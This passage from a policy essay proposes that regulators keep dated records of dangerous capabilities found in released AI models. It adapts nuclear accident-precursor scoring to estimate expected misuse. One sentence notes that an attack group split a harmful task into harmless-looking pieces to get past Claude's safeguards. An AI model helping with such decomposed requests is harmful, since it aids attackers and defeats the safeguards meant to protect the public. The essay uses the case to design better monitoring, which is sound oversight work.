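A threshold also treats small differences as large ones. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking challenges and scored 90% to its 87% on a test of breaking into web applications. Yet OpenAI treated the newer model as High, while its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* rated the older one below High. The stated reason was that the older model did not operate consistently enough. The distinction may be sound, but a regulator told only about High models would not have learned how close the older one was to the threshold.

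Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix propose a more gradual system in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). They break a dangerous capability down into precursory capabilities, the lesser abilities a model tends to show on the way to the full one, and sort these into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about precursory capabilities as soon as internal tests revealed them, before release. The institutes would protect this information more strictly as a capability approached the red line, and would share it with their counterparts in other countries.

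For cyberattacks, the zones might run from finding flaws, through writing parts of exploits, to attacking a hardened target without help. OpenAI's July results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which stopped short of a full autonomous attack, would fall in the middle. The company could report them to an institute without first deciding whether they crossed the threshold.

Pistillo and Stix designed the zones for models that developers have not yet released, but a regulator could use them for released models too. In the earlier example, where M's success rate rose from 2% to 4% to 7%, a boundary at 5% would require the developer to report the July result. A developer could still dispute which side of a boundary M was on, but less would depend on the answer if crossing it meant sending a short notice to an institute rather than halting development.

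A regulator could also use zones to decide which released models to retest first when a new technique appears. If M had shown several precursory abilities in February, it would have been among the first to be retested, and someone might have found the full ability well before August. But the developer assigns a model to a zone using the same elicitation it uses in its other tests. If that elicitation was too weak to reveal even the precursors, M would have started in the lowest zone on 1 March and crossed every boundary at once on 20 August.

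## Recording the capability as a condition and estimating its risk

If a regulator files the discovery of M's ability, the misuse and the threshold crossing as separate reports, none of them shows that the public could use M for the dangerous task for 198 days. The alternative is a single record of that condition, which the developer opens when somebody finds the ability and updates with dated entries for the misuse, the restriction and anything else that happens.

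### A record with dated entries

The top of the record identifies the condition by listing the exact model version, the task, the lowest-effort elicitation known to work, the success rate, who has access and which safeguards are active. Each entry below it needs two dates, when something happened and when the developer could first record it, because people learned of the events in M's history out of order. The table assumes the simplest version of that history, in which a plain prompt worked from the day of release.

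| Entry | When it happened | When it could go into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 1 March | 20 August as a presumption, 15 September after reruns |
| First known misuse | 10 May | 12 October |
| Discovery | 20 August | 20 August |
| Confirmation | 15 September | 15 September |
| Mitigation (restricted access) | 15 September | 15 September |
| Threshold declaration | 30 September | 30 September |
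| Closure | Not yet | |

On 1 September, the record would contain only the discovery and a presumed onset. From these, a regulator could already see that the public may have had the ability for 184 days and still has it. Once the developer added the May misuse on 12 October, anyone could see that it fell within the exposure time.

Exposure time does not need a separate entry because it is the time between onset and mitigation. The onset entry must accept a date range when the exact date cannot be determined, and more than one period when a filter worked only some of the time. A developer that revises a date should add the new date, give the reason for the change, and leave the old date visible.

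A record can stay open after the condition is mitigated. Restricting M ended the public's exposure, but the developer still has to test whether the restriction works, check its other models and search its logs. On 12 October the record has to stay open because the developer has just learned of a victim to warn. The record should reopen after closure if someone gets around the restriction or steals the weights.

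### What the OECD's form leaves out

The common reporting framework by Perset and colleagues is the obvious place to record a capability discovery, since the OECD wrote it for use across countries. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. A report can therefore meet all the mandatory criteria without naming the model or giving any dates.

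A developer could file M's ability on this form, because its severity levels include "hazard" and "serious hazard". But the developer would have to choose "other" for how the system relates to the incident, because options such as direct cause, contributing factor and intentional misuse don't describe an ability that nobody is known to have used. The form's only date is the "date of first known occurrence". One person filing in August might enter 20 August and another 1 March, and a third filing in October could reasonably enter 10 May.

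| Condition record | Nearest OECD criterion |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Name and version (optional) |
| Elicitation that works | Steps to reproduce the incident (optional) |
| Onset | None |
| Discovery and confirmation | None |
| First known misuse | Date of first known occurrence (optional) |
| Mitigation | Actions taken, with no date (optional) |
| Exposure time | None |
| Related models | None |
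| Period covered by log searches | None |
| Closure | None |

All of this could go in the box for additional information at the end of the form, but a regulator would then have to read that box on every form to count the dangerous conditions that were still open.

The gaps partly reflect where the criteria came from. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four resources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, two collections of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten because at least three of the four resources used them, and added 19 that supplied important missing details. The recall portal is the only resource mainly concerned with standing defects in products, so a criterion used only by the portal would not have been among the ten, though it could have been among the 19.

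A country can fix this while keeping the framework, which is meant to complement national rules. Perset and colleagues expect some reporting systems to adapt it, for instance by making more criteria mandatory. A regulator could require the version and all the dates in the condition record, then pass the shared fields to the OECD. Otherwise, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor would be unlikely to list M before a news outlet reported on it. In early 2025 the monitor still took its cases from news reports, though the OECD planned to let people submit them directly.

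### Other models with the same ability

When engineers find a fault in one system, they check which others share it. The nuclear industry calls this the extent of condition. A well-known fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why the question needs careful wording. Between 6 and 10 March 2002, the plant's owner told the NRC about a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to a letter from the agency (NRC, 2002). Boric acid from the cooling system had leaked through cracked tubes called nozzles and corroded the lid. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that only 6.35 mm of stainless steel remained at that spot, where 165 mm of carbon steel normally shields the top of the vessel.

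Nuclear Engineering International reported that no other plant appeared to be heading for the same damage. Cracked nozzles were a wider problem, which an investigator who asked only about cavities would have missed. In September 2004 the NRC was still estimating the risk from cracking events in fiscal years 2001 to 2003.

M's developer should likewise look for partial versions of the ability as well as the whole of it. It has three kinds of related model to check:

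- siblings, which it trained in much the same way as M but at a different size or for a different product;
- successors, which it trained later and which may well be more capable;
- derived models, which it or its customers made by fine-tuning M or by training a smaller model on M's outputs.

Siblings are easiest to test because the researcher's elicitation will probably run on them unchanged. Successors may need more urgent attention. If the developer released a successor on 1 August and cleared it with the same weak evaluation, restricting only M on 15 September would send users to a model that can do the same thing. Derived models are hardest to find because customers may not have told the developer about them. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the refusals these models inherited from M.

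Each model that has the ability needs its own record, because its onset date and users will differ from M's. A model that fails the task should also get an entry describing the elicitation methods testers used, so that someone can repeat the test when better tools appear.

### Searching the logs

NRC analysts already look back through old reports for events that occurred while a fault was present. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the example of a reactor that shuts down suddenly. All the equipment works as designed, and one of the backup cooling systems isn't needed. Twenty days later that system fails a test, and engineers work out that it would not have been available during the shutdown. The shutdown was therefore more dangerous than anyone thought at the time, and the analysts assess it together with the cooling system's failure.

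The misuse of M in May is similar, because it looked like an ordinary conversation until people knew what M could do. The developer should search conversations from the capability's presumed onset, not from its discovery. It should also stop deleting old conversations as soon as it hears from the researcher.

"No misuse found" means little unless the record also gives the period searched. If the developer normally keeps conversations for 90 days and stops deleting them on 20 August, it can search back only to 22 May. It would miss the first 82 of the 198 days, including the day of the misuse. Customers who run M inside their own products may have logs the developer cannot see, so the developer must ask them to search too.

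If the researcher used the public service, their conversations are a good test of the search method because they contain a known success at the dangerous task. A search that misses them is unlikely to find an attacker, and one that finds them may still miss someone who split the task into harmless-looking pieces, as the GTG-1002 group did with Claude.

The search should also cover signs that staff saw but did not understand. In 1999, workers at Davis-Besse had to clean the air coolers nine times, after several years when no cleaning was needed. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the owner attributed a reddish-brown discolouration to corrosion in the coolers themselves. The owner later said that staff had noticed each of the problems but not their "collective significance". M's developer might find support tickets or flagged conversations that make sense only in light of the August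 result.

### When the weights are public

If M's developer had released the weights openly, the record might never close. The developer could take down its copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, which would make new downloads harder, but people would keep the copies they already had. A log search would cover only the developer's service, because people who run M on their own computers leave no record with the developer. The first report of misuse would have to come from a victim, the police or an attacker who boasts about it.

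The condition can also end if success at the task stops being dangerous. In the water company version of M's history, the company could replace its outdated passwords, and M's ability to recover them would no longer threaten anyone there. Similarly, software makers can sometimes fix a whole class of flaws. An ability to help make a biological weapon is unlikely to become harmless this way.

The developer or regulator could review an open record just once a year, noting any new tools that make the task easier, any widely used derived models and any change in the likely targets. The regulator should hold its own copy of the record, because somebody else will have to take over the reviews if the developer goes out of business.

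### How nuclear analysts score a condition

Two conditions that both last 198 days can add very different amounts of danger. The NRC estimates such differences through its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program, which it set up in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the program to a review committee's 1978 recommendation to analyse possible precursors to accidents. The NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

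The analysts score events and conditions differently. An initiating event is something that could start an accident, such as the plant losing its outside power supply. Since the event has already happened, they calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the probability that the event would have led to core damage (serious overheating of the reactor's fuel), given whatever else was broken.

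If a pump was out of order but nothing called on it, there is no event to start from. The analysts calculate the probability of core damage over the exposure time with the pump broken, then subtract the probability over the same period with it working. They call the result the increase in core damage probability, ΔCDP. For small, constant rates it is approximately

ΔCDP ≈ (r₁ − r₀) × T

where r₁ is the yearly rate of core damage with the fault, r₀ is the rate without it and T is the exposure time in years. Suppose a fault raises the rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 a year and lasts 60 days. The increase is 0.00099 × 60/365, or about 0.00016.

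NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a condition as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000 and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. The same thresholds apply to events, except that the lowest is higher at some plants, which excludes routine shutdowns. The fault in the example would be an important precursor. If it had lasted a full year, its score would have been 0.00099, just below the threshold for a significant precursor, although the fault itself would have been no worse.

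The exposure time is therefore as important as the severity of the fault. The NRC warns analysts not to confuse exposure time with the time a component counts as out of service under the plant's licence, which typically starts when someone identifies the fault.

### When nobody knows the starting date

The NRC's handbook for these calculations, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), has rules for faults with an unknown onset. The exposure time depends on t, the time from when the component last worked to when the fault was discovered. If the fault came from gradual wear and could have begun at any point in that period, the exposure time is t/2 plus the repair time. If the component broke during its last use, or investigators cannot identify the mechanism, the exposure time is t plus the repair time. Investigators usually cap the exposure time at one year, even for a design fault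 as old as the plant, and mention the longer duration separately.

These rules are stricter than the reporting guidelines' presumption that a fault found by a timely test began on the day it was found. That presumption reduces paperwork for routine faults, but using it in a risk estimate would leave out most of the risk.

For M, the equivalent of repair time is the 26 days between the discovery and the restriction. If the ability came with the release, all of t counts, so the exposure time is 172 + 26 = 198 days. Halving t is appropriate if outside tools improved gradually. Suppose a thorough retest on 1 June had failed to elicit the ability, and nobody knows when after that the tools became good enough. Then t is 80 days, and the estimated exposure time is 40 + 26 = 66 days.

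The one-year limit would be useful for openly released weights, because a score that kept growing for as long as copies existed would eventually make every old model look catastrophic. A yearly score would show whether the danger was rising or falling.

### The score for Davis-Besse

The cavity at Davis-Besse caused no accident and released no radioactive material, so an event-based score would have had nothing to measure. *Transmittal of Preliminary Davis-Besse ASP Analysis for Internal and Licensee Peer Review* (Baranowsky, 2004) estimated the increase in core damage probability at six in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The analysis covered the year from February 2001 until the plant shut down in February 2002.

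The score combined several faults that the owner found on different dates. Staff discovered the leaking nozzles in February 2002, and investigation then revealed the cavity. In September they realised that loose paint and other debris could have blocked the intake for emergency cooling water. In October they found that debris could also have damaged the pumps. The reactor held no fuel by then, but all of these faults had been present together while it was running. If the lid had burst, the plant might have lost its coolant and been unable to replace it.

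Baranowsky treated the figure as approximate. His team varied one major assumption at a time and got results from the low thousandths to the low hundredths. Even the lower results were above the threshold, so the classification did not change. The NRC's list of significant precursors, revised in July 2024, contains nothing later than Davis-Besse.

### The expected misuses of Model M

The same method works for M if misuse takes the place of core damage. The rates here are invented. Suppose that, while nobody has published anything, people misuse M for the dangerous task 0.2 times a month on average. The researcher then publishes the finding on 20 August, and the rate rises to 1.0 a month until the developer restricts access. With months of 30.4 days, the expected number of misuses is

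0.2 × 172/30.4 + 1.0 × 26/30.4 ≈ 1.13 + 0.86 = 1.99

The 26 days after publication make up 13% of the exposure time but 43% of the expected misuses.

By the day of the discovery, the expected number of misuses is already 1.13. If misuses happen independently, the chance that at least one has occurred is 1 − e^(−1.13), or about 68%. At these rates, the developer should start searching its logs in August, on the assumption that it will probably find something, rather than wait for a victim to complain.

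The expected number of misuses counts attempts, whether or not they cause harm. A closer equivalent to ΔCDP would be the expected harm from those attempts minus the harm that the same people would have done without M. If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing serious harm with M's help and a 1% chance with other tools, M adds 4 percentage points per attempt, or about 0.08 additional cases of serious harm across 1.99 expected attempts. The nuclear thresholds would not transfer directly because they apply to reactor core damage. A regulator would need a very low threshold for an ability that could kill thousands of people and could tolerate a higher one for fraud.

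### Whom to tell, and when

Publication causes the jump in the misuse rate, so it matters who learns of the finding before the developer restricts access. The table compares four ways of handling the finding.

| After 20 August | Misuses expected after discovery | Total since release |
|---|---|---|
| Public at once, restricted after 26 days | 0.86 | 1.99 |
| Private, restricted after 26 days | 0.17 | 1.30 |
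| Public at once, restricted after 3 days | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| Private, restricted after 3 days | 0.02 | 1.15 |

If the developer takes 26 days either way, a private report avoids about 0.68 misuses. This supports telling the developer and the regulator first, and the public once the restriction is in place. Likely targets may need a private warning in between so they can protect themselves.

Publishing the discovery can be safer than reporting it privately if it makes the developer act much sooner. At five times the usual rate of misuse, 5.2 days of public exposure produce as many expected misuses as 26 days of private exposure. Publication would be slightly safer if it embarrassed the developer into restricting M within five days and a private report would let it take 26. Security researchers have long used this argument against companies that are slow to act on reports of software flaws.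 A regulator can address it by setting a short deadline for acting on a private report, after which the researcher is free to publish.

Most of the remaining misuses happen before anyone finds the ability, so no reporting deadline can prevent them. Finding it with a retest on 1 June and restricting it immediately would have avoided about 0.53 of the 1.13 misuses expected by 20 August.

When a model's weights are openly released, there is no restriction to wait for before disclosing a capability, so once defenders have had some weeks to prepare, keeping quiet about it mostly disadvantages people who have not been warned.

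The regulator can also publish the score without the method. The NRC did this with Davis-Besse. Baranowsky's summary gave the probability and described the faults, but the agency withheld the detailed analysis because it could have helped someone plan an attack on the plant.

### Unknown rates and adapting attackers

One objection is that nobody knows the misuse rate for any dangerous ability of an AI model, so the calculation only makes guesses look precise. The logs would leave the rate very uncertain even if the search caught every misuse and found only the one in May during the 172 days before discovery. The best estimate would be 0.18 misuses a month, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.004 to almost 1.0, with the upper bound more than 200 times the lower.

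Some conclusions don't require knowing the original rate of misuse, because they depend only on how much publication multiplies it. If the rate is multiplied by k for the last 26 days, after 172 days at the original rate, the share of misuses in those 26 days is 26k/(172 + 26k).

| Effect of publication on the misuse rate | Share of misuses in the last 26 days |
|---|---|
| No change | 13% |
| Doubles | 23% |
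| Five times higher | 43% |
| Ten times higher | 60% |

The regulator can therefore decide that early publication is risky without knowing the absolute rate, but it needs the rate to decide whether M's score passes a fixed threshold. It should use a range of rates, as the Davis-Besse analysts did, and treat the score as undecided if the resulting scores fall on both sides of the threshold.

The nuclear program also began with crude models. According to Sattison, these largely ignored differences between plants and covered only four kinds of initiating event, but were good enough for estimating risk across the industry. He says the reports cannot show overall trends over the years, because the analysts changed their models and selection criteria so often. An AI regulator that expects to improve its methods should keep the original data so that it can rescore old records.

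This reply has limits, because nuclear analysts could estimate failure rates from operating records and repeated equipment tests. Sattison says that a precursor program needs risk assessment mature enough for people to trust that it has identified the possible accident sequences. Risk assessment of how people might misuse a general-purpose model is not yet that mature. Scores for AI conditions are probably good enough for deciding which records to investigate first, but not for telling the public that a model is safe.

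Unlike pumps, attackers adapt. They read the news, share methods and switch to another model when one becomes unavailable. The calculation for M already accounts for one such reaction by using a higher rate after publication, and an analyst can add more periods with different rates. The baseline should account for switching between models. If attackers could immediately replace M with an equally capable rival, M adds little danger on its own, and restricting it prevents little harm unless the rival's developer also acts. This is a strong reason to tell other developers which technique worked.

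Repeated misuse by the same group is harder to handle. An attacker who discovers the ability may use it twenty times in a week, so misuses will not be independent, and the 68% figure could be too high even if the average is right. Analysts could instead count attackers and separately estimate how much damage each might do.

### Counting conditions and incidents

Critics could also object that condition records would outnumber events in the incident statistics, as they do in the nuclear figures. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) counted 149 precursors over the previous decade, of which 99 were degraded conditions and 50 were initiating events. About a quarter of the conditions had existed for at least ten years. A public total that mixed the two would be mostly conditions, even though initiating events made up 58% of the most serious precursors, those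 with a score of at least one in 100,000.

The NRC keeps the workload manageable by screening. For 2024, it set aside 141 licensee reports, or 85%, after an initial check and analysed the other 24, nine of which turned out to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding that the licensee had not reported, so the agency could not rely on reports alone. Screening can be too strict. Sattison describes how analysts realised in the late 1990s that a key component could pose a significant risk if it was out of order for long enough, even with backups available, and changed their search to catch such cases. Similarly, an AI regulator that screened only for dramatic abilities could miss a modest one that millions of people had used for a year.

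Double counting is a problem mainly when each report becomes its own incident. M would then appear in the statistics up to four times, for the discovery, the misuse, the threshold declaration and the condition. With a condition record, M appears once as a condition, and the May misuse appears once as a linked incident if it did harm. The OECD's form allows more than one answer under severity, so a single report might still count as both a hazard and an incident.

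When a plant has both an initiating event and a degraded condition, the NRC calculates both scores and uses the higher one. On the invented figures for M, the May misuse had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and the condition added about 0.08 expected cases over the whole period, so the regulator would record 0.08. Adding the two would count the May misuse twice, since the estimate for the condition already covers May.

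Whether to combine several conditions depends on what the regulator wants to know. The NRC's inspection program rated the Davis-Besse faults separately because it was judging the owner's performance on each. It rated the damaged lid red (the most serious rating), the debris yellow and the pumps white. The precursor program combined them because a real accident would have involved all of them at once. If one weak evaluation had cleared M and four other models with the same ability, a regulator judging the developer might count one testing failure. A regulator estimating the danger to the public would add up the misuses expected from all five models, leaving out any that would only have moved from one model to another.
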